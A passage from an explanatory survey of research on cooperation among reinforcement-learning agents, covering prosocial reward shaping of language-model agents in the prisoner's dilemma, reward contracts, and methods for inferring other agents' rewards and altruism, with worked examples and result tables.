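The same idea works on language models, at least in small games. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used PPO to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the payoff table and both players' last moves but didn't name the game, and it called the two moves "action1" and "action2". The researchers compared several rewards:

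- The selfish reward was the model's own payoff.
- The "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' payoffs.
- The "deontological" reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, the selfish model learned to defect and the utilitarian model learned to cooperate. The utilitarian result matches the threshold calculation, because adding the payoffs is equivalent to λ = 0.5, well above the 0.25 this game requires. Adding them also makes cooperating worth 2 points more than defecting, whatever the partner does. The selfish result is a weaker baseline than it seems, since a patient selfish player should cooperate with tit-for-tat. The selfish model probably learned to pursue the immediate payoff.

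The deontological model gave no weight to its partner's payoff, yet it almost never defected against a cooperator. It also came to cooperate in general, although its reward gave it no reason to cooperate with a defector. A rule about conduct can therefore produce much of the same behaviour as giving weight to the partner's payoff, and the agent needs to remember only the partner's last move.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with new names for the moves. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where the highest total requires defection. Cooperating had always increased the total in training, and the model had apparently learned to cooperate without learning to work out which move would increase the total in other games. When the researchers kept the original names but swapped their meanings, the trained models failed to adjust.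 *MoralReason* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned a general moral framework.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trains GPT-4o on examples instead of by trial and error. The examples are based on the calculated best strategies for a selfish player and a "moral" player in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn. The moral player follows an economic model called *homo moralis*, which gives weight to what a player would earn if its partner acted the same way. Like the deontological reward, this motive is a principle of conduct rather than concern for the partner's payoff.

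### Solving the game or changing it

If the designer rewrites the agents' objectives until cooperation is the best choice, the agents no longer face a dilemma, so their cooperation proves little. This objection applies to every method in this section. Hughes and colleagues raise it against training agents on the group's total reward, which they say "assumes away the problem" of how individuals come to be altruistic. A similar objection applies to their own agents, since they wrote guilt and envy into the objectives by hand. They leave open whether such preferences could evolve.

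For the matrix games, the objection is largely right. Once λ is above 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, any competent learner will cooperate, and the experiment mainly confirms the algebra. The outcome is less certain in grid worlds, where agents still have to discover how to cooperate and divide the work, and where the rules don't make it obvious how much weight they need to give others' rewards. The environment also still gives its original rewards, so a higher collective return is a real gain even if the agents were pursuing something else.

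The harder part of the objection is explaining why anyone would build such an agent. Willis and colleagues argue that added motives may not be rational for self-interested agents to adopt. Suppose two designers each choose whether to make their agent selfish (λ = 0) or concerned (λ = 0.5), and the agents then play a single round with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two concerned agents earn 3 each and two selfish ones earn 1 each. If only one is concerned, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. The designers therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma that the concern was supposed to remove. A single designer who controls all the agents doesn't have this problem, and neither does a designer whose agent faces a stag hunt with a partner that learns.

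Willis and colleagues propose instead that selfish agents sign a binding contract to exchange fixed shares of their actual rewards. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, each player can keep up to three quarters of its reward and still have reason to cooperate. If the contract takes effect only when both sign, both have reason to sign, because it raises their payoffs from 1 to 3. The learners' objective is the same as with a concern weight of 0.25, but the agents actually transfer rewards, which makes a large difference to any agent whose work earns none directly. In Clean Up with seven agents and *s* = 0.25, an agent that cleans all day and eats nothing would receive one eighth of the group's reward, or about 577 out of 4,613, whereas it would receive nothing with a concern weight alone. The contract requires a currency that all the agents value equally and some means of enforcement.

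Hughes and colleagues also object to group rewards because agents may not have access to one another's rewards, for example for privacy reasons. But their own agents observe everyone's running score, and those of McKee and colleagues need the others' rewards to calculate the angle. An agent under a contract at least learns something about the others' rewards by receiving its share of them as a payment, whereas an agent that is only meant to care about the others has no such source of information once the designer stops supplying their rewards.

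## Estimating rewards that cannot be seen

An agent that isn't given its partner's rewards has to estimate them. It can infer them from the partner's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning, or it can use projection, estimating what it would itself want or gain in the partner's position. Projection needs less data, but it assumes that the two agents are alike.

### Three motives for the same act

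An agent that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 may value something about cooperating that the payoff table leaves out, care about its partner's reward, or expect its partner to cooperate in return. All three motives can produce the same behaviour.

If the partner expects the other player to cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth 5λ − 1.5 more to it than defecting, or 1.5 more when λ = 0.6. A selfish partner loses 1.5 by cooperating, but it would have the same 1.5 advantage if it got a private reward of 3 for the act itself or a return favour it valued at 3. An observer who sees only rounds like this one, no matter how many, can't tell these partners apart.

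### Updating a belief after each move

An observer can still learn something if it considers only some of the explanations. Suppose it thinks the partner has either λ = 0 or λ = 0.6, with equal probability. It also assumes that the partner usually picks the better action but sometimes doesn't:

$$P(\text{cooperate})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(5\lambda-1.5)}}$$

The precision β sets how reliably the partner chooses the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high values it hardly ever makes a mistake. With β = 1, Bayes' rule gives the following beliefs:

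| | Selfish (λ = 0) | Caring (λ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of cooperating | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of cooperating | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Belief at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after one cooperative move | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Belief after two | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the partner cares by about 4.5, and each defection divides them by the same number. The strength of this evidence depends largely on the assumed precision, β. One cooperative move would raise the probability that the partner cares to only 0.57 at β = 0.2, but to 0.99 at β = 3.

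The observer may also consider a third type, the strategic partner, who is selfish but expects a return worth 3. If each type starts with a probability of one third, one cooperative move raises the caring and strategic types to 0.45 each and lowers the plain selfish type to 0.10. Further cooperation nearly rules out the plain selfish type but leaves the other two tied near 0.50. To tell them apart, the observer has to see the partner in a different situation, such as a round that the partner knows is the last. The strategic partner then expects no return and cooperates with probability 0.18, so a cooperative move would raise the probability of the caring type from 0.50 to 0.82.

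An observer who leaves out the strategic type can become very confident in a wrong conclusion. Selfish Q-learners that settle on Pavlov cooperate in nearly every round. After five rounds of cooperation, the observer in the table would be more than 99.9% sure that such a learner cares about its partner.

### Choices that separate the motives

Experiments with people use the same idea. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed a repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare how the same person acts with and without future interaction, controlling for what that person expects of the other player. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, compared play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with giving in a dictator game, where one player decides how much a passive recipient gets. People who gave more also cooperated more, but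 only when the repeated game had no cooperative equilibrium. Cooperation was therefore poor evidence of altruism when a selfish player could also gain from it.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, removed strategy altogether. In their game, a chooser picks one of two fixed allocations, and the recipient can't respond. One experiment used four computer-controlled choosers, each with fixed weights on its own payoff and the recipient's. Most single choices fitted several of them, but two well-chosen offers are enough to identify all four:

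| Chooser (own weight, other's weight) | Gives up 2 so that the other gains 4? | Takes 2 if the other also gains 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (1, 1) | yes | yes |
| Selfish (1, 0) | no | yes |
| Competitive (1, −1) | no | no |
| Masochistic (−1, 0) | yes | no |

Dividing a fixed sum is less informative. Every unit a richer player gives away also narrows the gap between the players, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality.

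Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairs in which a Bayesian observer watched 24 choices between random allocations. By the end, the observer's estimates of altruism correlated at 0.886 with the true values. The correlation was about 0.94 for the most consistent choosers and 0.82 for the most erratic. The simulated choosers followed the kind of decision rule that the observer assumed, so the test measures how well the method works when that assumption is correct.

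Participants initially expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but people's choices showed that they minded being ahead more. Most people valued a stranger's payoff, but gave their own about nine times as much weight. If we ignore the separate effects of inequality, this weighting corresponds to λ = 0.1, half the value at which cooperation can become worthwhile in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above.

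Concern for reputation is another motive. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. A player interested only in money should steal, but the contestants split about half the time. The model infers how much a player cares about money, about inequality, and about what the audience will conclude about them. When a player splits, the model raises its estimates of how much the player dislikes taking an unfair share and how much they want to appear to dislike it. Human observers made very similar inferences. The study tested whether the model agreed with these observers, not whether either was right about the contestants.

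### A partner who may not be rational

All these methods assume that the partner tends to choose what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Take a partner who always helps. Its behaviour fits at least three odd explanations:

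- It wants nothing and helps out of a fixed habit.
- It gets a reward for each particular act it performs, and has no further aim.
- It gets a penalty for each of those acts, and always chooses the worst available action.

Observing more behaviour doesn't help to choose between the three explanations, because each already predicts everything the partner does. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that odd explanations like these are among the simplest, while a realistic account of a person's aims and biases is more complex. Their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring complexity, which they acknowledge is an open question.

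The observer therefore has to assume something about how the partner plans. The formula with β is one such assumption, and it works if the partner's mistakes are random. If the partner repeatedly makes the same mistake, the observer will take the mistake for a preference. The problem is milder for an experimenter who built the partner and knows its learning rule than for an agent that meets a person or an unknown program.

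### Watching the same agent in several groups

Even if the partner plans well, an observer still has to separate what it wants for itself from how much it cares about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when this is possible. In their model, an agent *i* in a group of *n* has an intrinsic reward *r*ᵢ of its own and pursues

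$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\kappa_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

The altruism level κ (λ in the paper) is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. Unlike with the concern weight λ, the agent's own reward always has a weight of 1. With two agents, λ = κ/(1 + κ), so κ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and κ = 1.5 to λ = 0.6. The total weight grows with κ, which makes choices more consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a partner with κ = 1.5 would cooperate 98% of the time, compared with 82% for a partner with λ = 0.6.

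An agent that wants to help needs to separate its partner's intrinsic reward from whatever else the partner pursues. If it gave weight to all of a spiteful partner's goals, it would also help that partner harm others.

The theory assumes that the observed agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each chooses better actions more often than worse ones and takes into account how the others actually behave. If the observer sees only one group, it can't fully recover the intrinsic rewards, even if it knows everyone's altruism level. Adding a reward for reaching some state and an equal penalty for leaving it, discounted appropriately, wouldn't change the agents' behavior. An observer who sees a cook fetch a plate, for example, can't tell whether the cook likes holding plates or only wants to serve the soup.

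Observing the agents in a second group can resolve much of this ambiguity, because the same act leads to different results when the partners behave differently. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer who sees every agent in two sufficiently different groups can identify the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. For games with *n* players, *n* + 1 agents arranged in three groups can be enough. In a two-player game, this means three agents who meet in all three possible pairs.

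Suppose a cook hands plates to a colleague who gets a reward of 2 from each plate. A caring cook who weights the colleague's reward by κ = 0.5 gains 1 per plate. A selfish cook who enjoys handing over plates, and gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for each, gains the same amount. If a new colleague has no use for plates, the caring cook has no reason to hand them over, but the selfish cook still does.

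The result depends on fairly strong assumptions. The agents must know one another's intrinsic rewards, and each must care equally about everyone it meets. Their behaviour depends only on the current state of the game, so the model cannot represent an agent that cooperates because it remembers past favours and expects new ones, unless the state includes that history. Checking whether two groups differ enough is also hard in practice.

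Other work makes the problem easier by restricting the game. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, recovers rewards from quantal response equilibria in two-player zero-sum games, where the question of concern for the other player doesn't arise.

### Two ways to compute the estimates

Villin and Dimitrakakis turn the theory into two Bayesian methods that combine evidence from all the groups. For each candidate set of rewards and altruism levels, the direct reward posterior (DRP) calculates the equilibrium and how probable the observed behaviour would be under it. DRP is slow because it has to calculate a new equilibrium for every candidate.

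The policy-oriented reward posterior (PORP) first estimates the agents' policies from their behaviour. It then assigns higher probability to rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. The researchers tried two measures of closeness. The QRE imitation gap (QIG) is the most any agent could gain by switching to its best policy. The policy stability gap (PSG) compares each agent's policy with the noisy choices that the candidate rewards would produce, given how the others behave.

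In the earlier example, suppose the partner cooperates 80% of the time. The noisy choice rule predicts 82% for the caring type (λ = 0.6) and 18% for the selfish type (λ = 0). The PSG, which uses a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is about 0.001 for the caring type and 0.90 for the selfish type. PORP would therefore strongly favour the caring type, without calculating an equilibrium.

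PSG also has the advantage of not needing a unique equilibrium. The equilibrium for given rewards is unique only if the agents are noisy enough, though Villin and Dimitrakakis treat it as unique. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two players with a precision of 3 have three equilibria, in which they hunt the stag about 7%, 50% or 93% of the time. DRP would require choosing which one to compare with the observed behaviour, while PSG allows any of them.

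### How well the methods recovered altruism

The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents played in all four possible groups of three, with altruism levels between −5 and 5. Every method received 200 records of 1,000 steps each. The researchers compared their methods with two existing ones, MAMQL and MAAIRL, which they adapted to the same reward model but gave records from one group only. The table shows the errors in altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1:

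| Method | Four groups | One group | Computing time in seconds, with all the groups the method uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG | 0.024 | 0.352 | 384 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 | 6,200 |
| PORP with QIG | 0.392 | 1.431 | 684 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 | 312 |
| MAAIRL | – | 3.313 | 2,917 |

For PORP with PSG, seeing four groups instead of one cut the error in altruism to about a fifteenth and the error in intrinsic rewards to about a seventh, with the same amount of data. DRP did nearly as well with one group as with four, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. Its starting assumptions about likely rewards may have resolved this ambiguity. DRP also benefited because the agents behaved exactly as it assumes, in a quantal response equilibrium. It was less reliable in games with four players, where more data made it worse.

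Villin and Dimitrakakis also found that rewards were difficult to infer when agents behaved very randomly or almost perfectly. Perfect choices make it hard to tell how strong a motive is, because in the prisoner's dilemma a partner that chooses perfectly cooperates just as often with λ = 0.5 as with λ = 0.9. When the researchers began by assuming that every possible reward was almost equally likely, their estimates of intrinsic rewards were no better than guesses.

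### Helping on the basis of an estimate

A second experiment tested whether the estimates were good enough to act on. It used a small kitchen game based on Overcooked, in which two of three chefs work together at a time. One chef gets a reward for delivering soup, another for cooking it, and the third for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After estimating the chefs' rewards from 1,000 records, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner that pursued the estimated rewards, with an altruism level they set between −8 and 8. The remaining chef selfishly pursued its own true reward.

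They then compared the remaining chef's results with what it would have achieved beside an AI partner that knew the true rewards. The errors, averaged over all altruism levels and five seeds, were:

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORP with PSG, three groups | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PORP with PSG, one group | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
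| MAMQL, one group | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
| Copying the observed behaviour | – | – | 0.548 |

PORP with three groups produced a helpful partner even though it had never observed a helpful chef. With MAMQL's estimates, raising the AI partner's altruism didn't improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse. As its altruism rose, the partner gave more weight to rewards that the chef didn't have.

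The experiment shows that an agent can learn to help a selfish partner from a record of the partner's behaviour. It doesn't test whether two agents that estimate each other's rewards would come to cooperate. The observers also knew the rules of each game, and the games were small enough for the methods to work without neural networks.

### Using one's own policy to understand another

Projection avoids the need to learn a separate model of the partner. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach to deep reinforcement learning with a method called Self Other-Modeling. The method draws on the idea from cognitive science that people sometimes understand others by simulating them with their own minds.

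Each agent has a neural network whose inputs are the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal. The network's output is a probability for each action. To improve its guess, the agent takes the following steps:

1. It observes the other agent's action.
2. It runs its own network from the other agent's position, with the guess in the place of its own goal.
3. It adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to make the observed action more likely.
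4. It uses the most likely goal when it chooses its own next action.

The network doesn't change during these steps. The method still infers the other agent's reward from its behaviour, but it fills the gap Armstrong and Mindermann describe by assuming that the other agent plans the way the agent itself does.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method in three games. In their coin game, unlike the Coin Game used to study social dilemmas, both agents receive the same reward. Each agent has a secret colour, and the pair does best by collecting coins of both agents' colours while avoiding a third. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected more coins of the partner's colour than of the third colour. Agents that had learned only to predict the partner's next action were right about half the time, but they collected equal numbers of the two colours, so they had not worked out which one was the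 partner's.

In a second game, two agents competed for ingredients, and only one of them could complete its recipe. Agents using Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against agents without it, but lost clearly to an agent that knew its rival's true goal. In the third game, one agent had to hold a door open for the other. The method's advantage was smaller here, partly because the agents needed more steps to work out each other's goals. Across the three games, the method identified the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes.

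None of these games is a social dilemma. The results show that knowing another agent's goal helps when the two share a reward, and helps an agent beat its opponent when they compete. They don't show what a selfish agent would do with that knowledge in a game where it gains by exploiting a cooperator.

Kong and colleagues later used projection to judge how friendly another agent is. Their agent compares the value of what happened with the average value of the actions the other agent might have taken, using its own perspective to predict how likely each one was. Suppose both players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent gets 3 instead of the 0 it would have got if its partner had defected. If the agent expected cooperation with a probability of 20%, the average is 0.6, so the partner's move is worth 2.4 more than expected. At 90%, the difference is only 0.3. A strategic partner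 who makes the same move gets the same score as a caring one.

### When the other agent is different

Projection fails when the agents' goals, abilities or roles differ in ways that the modeling agent doesn't allow for. Self Other-Modeling lets the other agent have a different goal, but only one of the goals that the modeling agent has itself learned to pursue. It worked in the door game because every agent learned both roles. An agent that had only walked through doors would have no experience to help it interpret a partner waiting at a switch. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners that differ from the modeling agent to future work.

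Later methods, including Empathic DQN, EMOTE and the self-referenced learner of Mohamed and colleagues, project the agent's own rewards or values onto others. If both agents value the same events equally, such an agent can use a single event to estimate what its partner gained, whereas inverse reinforcement learning may need thousands of steps. If they don't, more observation won't necessarily correct the error. In the kitchen game, a chef that values only deliveries would conclude that its colleague does too, and would try to help with deliveries even if the colleague gets a reward only for cooking. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, Repacholi and Gopnik showed that children recognise by about 18 months that other people's preferences can differ from their own.

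## Cooperating on estimated rewards

In the kitchen experiment, only one agent acted on an estimate of the other's rewards. Experiments that use projection test most directly whether whole groups can cooperate as well with estimated rewards as with true ones.

### Imagining the other agent's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, started from a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table. Their Empathic DQN has two networks. Q estimates the agent's own long-run reward as usual. A second network, Q-emp, also counts another agent's prospects, and it chooses the actions. At each step the agent does the following:

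1. It takes the action that Q-emp rates highest, apart from occasional random moves.
2. It observes its reward and the next state.
3. It updates Q.
4. It locates the other agent and constructs an imagined state in which the two have swapped places.
5. It takes the highest Q-value in that imagined state as an estimate of the other agent's prospects.
6. It combines its own value and the other's into a single target.
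7. It updates Q-emp towards the target.

Let *s′* be the next state and *s̃′* the same state with the agents swapped. In terms of the concern weight λ, the target is

$$y^{emp}=(1-\lambda)\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big]+\lambda\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\tilde{s}',a')$$

Bussmann and colleagues call 1 − λ "selfishness", and at λ = 0 the agent is an ordinary DQN. The second part is the discounted value of being where the other agent is, and it includes no reward for that agent.

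Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent gets 1 for every step it stays in operation. One move lets it hurt the other agent and leads to a state with a value of 50 for itself and 20 when swapped. A second move keeps the agent at a distance and leads to a value of 45 in both the actual and swapped states. A selfish agent prefers the first move because its target is 50.5, compared with 45.6 for the second. At λ = 0.5 the targets are 35.2 and 45.1, so the agent keeps its distance.

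In the first test, a robot shared a small grid with a cat that moved at random. If they collided, the one that had been above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, and the cat left the grid if it was harmed. The robot earned a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. Robots with more concern for the cat harmed it less often, but they survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. The cat was the only danger, so a robot that got rid of it was safe from then on. The less selfish robots did eventually learn to survive without harming the cat.

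In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human share nine batteries. The first battery an agent collects is worth 1.0 to it, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot that takes all nine gets 5.4. If it takes five and the human takes the other four, the robot gets 4.0 and the human 3.4, for a total of 7.4. Returns were most equal at λ = 0.5. A robot with λ = 0.75 took fewer batteries than the human did.

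Neither the cat nor the human learns anything, so these results show reduced harm, not mutual cooperation. The estimate of the human's reward is also too high, because Q measures what a position is worth to a competent robot, and a human who wanders at random will get less out of it. Bussmann and colleagues wrote the place-swapping procedure by hand, and they acknowledge that it requires omniscience, since it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

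### Translating the other agent's goals

If a robot that likes batteries assumes that others share its tastes, it will conclude that a cat likes batteries too. In *EMOTE* (2024), Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that for everything one agent values, there is something the other values about as much. In their example, someone who loves chocolate but dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice eater's pleasure by imagining chocolate instead.

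The method adds a network that redraws the scene as the other agent sees it. The network learns to meet two demands. The learner's own best action in the redrawn scene should match what the other agent actually did, and the redrawn scene should differ from the original as little as possible. If the learner collects red pellets and the other agent walks towards green ones, painting the green pellets red meets both demands. The learner then applies its own Q-function to the redrawn scene and recovers a reward by running the Q-learning target backwards:

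$$\hat{R}(s,a)=\hat{Q}(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a')$$

If an action is worth 10, the best next action is worth 9 and γ is 0.9, the inferred reward is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. The learner adds these inferred rewards to its own objective. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, but the method doesn't have to choose among them because the learner's Q-function fixes the scale. This works only if the analogy is assumed to hold.

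Senadeera and colleagues tested two versions of EMOTE, one that redraws the scene feature by feature and one that redraws the whole image. In every game the learner's main task is to collect its own pellets. In the three-agent game it can step on the others' pellets on the way. In the assistive games it can press a button that opens a door for the other agent, and in the adversarial games the two agents can harm each other. The researchers compared EMOTE with a hand-coded translation of the scene and with an agent from *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022), which gets its estimates from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

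| Game and measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents: pellets taken from each of the others | 2.38, 1.66 | – | 1.88, 1.25 | 1.75, 1.08 | 1.75, 1.08 |
| Assistive 1: share of games with door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 2: the same | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial 1: share of games with other agent harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
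| Adversarial 2: the same | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

EMOTE made the learner more considerate than the selfish baseline in all five games. In the assistive games, the learner did no worse for itself. In the second adversarial game, its own success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.44 or 0.47. EMOTE's advantage over other ways of estimating rewards is less clear. In the three-agent game, a learner using an older inverse reinforcement learning method took 1.90 and 1.26 pellets from the other two agents, nearly the same as with the feature-by-feature version.

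Surprisingly, both learned versions opened the door more often than the hand-coded one in the second assistive game, although the reported ranges overlap. The network sometimes redrew the button as a pellet. The other agent had no use for the button but kept walking towards the door behind the button, so the mistake may have directed the learner to the right spot.

EMOTE also needs the other agent's goals to be about as complex as the learner's. Its other agents follow fixed policies, so they can't reciprocate.

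### An estimate without concern

A good estimate doesn't make an agent helpful unless the agent gives it weight, as Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, found with PPO agents that have to keep their energy near a set level. One agent can fetch food and either eat it or carry it to a partner at the far end of a corridor, who can't reach any. The partner's energy level is hidden, but it produces an outward "expression" of five numbers, through a fixed network that is the same for both agents. The first agent trains a decoder on its own expressions and energy levels and then applies it to the partner's expression. An episode ends when either agent's energy leaves a safe range, so a long episode means that both were fed. The average lengths over 20 runs were:

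| Use of the estimated energy level | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The agent observes it but gives it no weight | 342 | 295 |
| It has a weight of 0.5 in the objective, but the agent doesn't observe it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Training the decoder made almost no difference in the top row but more than doubled survival in the bottom row, because there the agent could bring food when the partner needed it. An agent that cared but couldn't observe the estimate fed its partner indiscriminately. Here too, only the agent can help, since the partner has no actions.

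### Learning one's own reward and applying it to others

Mohamed and colleagues provide the main evidence on groups in which every agent learns. Each agent trains independently with PPO. During training it receives everything the others observed and did, but only its own reward. (Morri and colleagues also do without shared rewards, but their agent predicts its opponent instead of caring about it.)

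Agent *i* fits a reward model *f*ᵢ to its own experience. The model takes an observation, an action and the next observation, and predicts the reward. The agent then feeds it another agent's experience:

$$\hat{r}_{ij}=f_i(o_j,a_j,o_j')$$

An agent that has left through the door in Escape Room has learned that standing at an open door earns a reward of 10. When it sees another agent there, its model predicts a reward of 10 for that agent too. This works because every agent gets the same reward for the same event and each observation is centred on the agent it belongs to. Each agent also keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments for further training, because an agent that switched to cleaning would otherwise forget what eating an apple looks like.

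The predicted rewards feed a running score for each agent, of the kind that Hughes and colleagues used for guilt and envy. A running score only covers the past, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off although apples are about to grow for it. An optional look-ahead corrects for this with the observer's own critic *V*ᵢ, the part of PPO that estimates future reward:

$$x_{ij}=e_{ij}+w\,\gamma\,V_i(o_j')$$

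Here *e*ᵢⱼ is the running score, and *w* puts the two terms on the same scale. The two terms are about equal for an agent with a steady income.

The estimate can enter learning in two places. Self-referenced reward (SRR) adds a social term, calculated from these scores, to the agent's reward, so the agent's critic learns to expect it as well. Self-referenced advantage (SRA) leaves the reward alone and changes how much credit each action gets. PPO normally credits an action with *A*ᵢ, the amount by which the agent's own results beat expectations. For a benevolent agent, SRA uses

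$$\Psi_i=A_i+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat{A}_{ij}$$

where *Â*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity for agent *j*, as judged by agent *i*'s reward model and critic, and both are first rescaled to a common spread. Suppose an agent eats the last apple in a patch. Its own results beat expectations by 1, the others' fall short by 0.5 on average, and α is 3. The action's credit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat it.

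Mohamed and colleagues combined both methods with three social preferences: benevolence (which adds the others' average outcome), inequity aversion and social value orientation. They compared these combinations with plain PPO and with learners that have the same preferences but use the true rewards.

### Results in three games

The table shows averages over the eight held-out seeds, using settings chosen by collective return. Escape Room and Clean Up have five agents, and Commons Harvest has seven.

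| Learner | Escape Room: collective | Clean Up: collective | Clean Up: lowest | Clean Up: Nash welfare | Harvest: collective | Harvest: lowest | Harvest: Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.25 | 248 | 5 | 37 | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| True rewards, benevolent | 17 | 1,530 | 0 | 70 | 657 | 0.6 | 6 |
| SRA, benevolent | 15.75 | 1,286 | 83 | 214 | 416 | 8.5 | 36 |
| True rewards, inequity-averse | 17 | 964 | 96 | 178 | −1,935 | −771 | 0.2 |
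| SRR with look-ahead, inequity-averse | 17 | 1,353 | 252 | 270 | 271 | 0.3 | 15 |

In Escape Room, plain PPO agents never learn to pull the lever. Inequity-averse SRR agents reach the optimum of 17 in every run, as do agents with the true rewards. Benevolent SRA averages 15.75, which, with its reported spread, would be consistent with seven runs at 17 and one at 7. A group earns 7 when three agents pull, one leaves and one stands aside. Benevolent SRR agents without the look-ahead earn nothing. They stop pulling before they have seen enough open doors, so no agent's experience contains rewards for their reward models to learn from.

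In every group that escaped, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes and reduced an agent's gains when it had been ahead. In inequity-averse SRR groups, the lowest return rose from −1 to 1.27, and the agents shared the lever in all eight runs. But the collective return fell to 13.1. The agents now chose independently whether to pull. If each pulls with probability 0.35, exactly three of five do so with probability 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches the share the researchers observed. In a smaller test with SRA agents, replacing the private ledgers with one accurate shared ledger made no real difference. The agents already had enough information about who had borne the burden in the past, but they had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

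In Clean Up, the benevolent group with true rewards harvested the most apples of any group in the table, but its poorest agent got none. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while its richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. A true-reward group with social value orientation, whose setting was chosen by Nash welfare, harvested 1,710 apples and also left its poorest agent with none. In the inequity-averse SRR group, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. This group harvested 12% less than the benevolent true-reward group, a difference that could be chance given the 95% intervals of ±93 and ±289 apples. Chance could not explain the difference between the poorest agents, who got 252 apples in the SRR group and none in the benevolent group.

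Total production in Commons Harvest is still clearly higher with true rewards. Benevolent agents using true rewards collected 657, and those with social value orientation 744, against 416 for the best self-referenced group. But the extra apples went to very few agents, and one agent in the benevolent group took about 560 of the 657. The reward estimates are also weakest in this game. The reward model uses image features that the network learned for choosing actions, and the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominates what the model learns.

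The SRA group harvested about twice as much as plain PPO, but not all of this gain is evidence of concern for others. The rescaling control, which ignores the other agents, had the highest Nash welfare in this game, and its intervals overlap with the SRA group's for both harvest and Nash welfare. A good part of the improvement over PPO may therefore come from changing the learning signal, regardless of whether the new signal includes information about other agents.

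### Why a worse estimate can give a fairer result

Benevolent SRR and SRA agents use the same kind of reward estimate but differ in how it affects learning. In Clean Up, the benevolent SRR agents harvested 1,512 apples and left their poorest agent with nothing, much like the true-reward group. Errors in the estimates therefore can't explain why returns were more evenly spread among the benevolent SRA agents.

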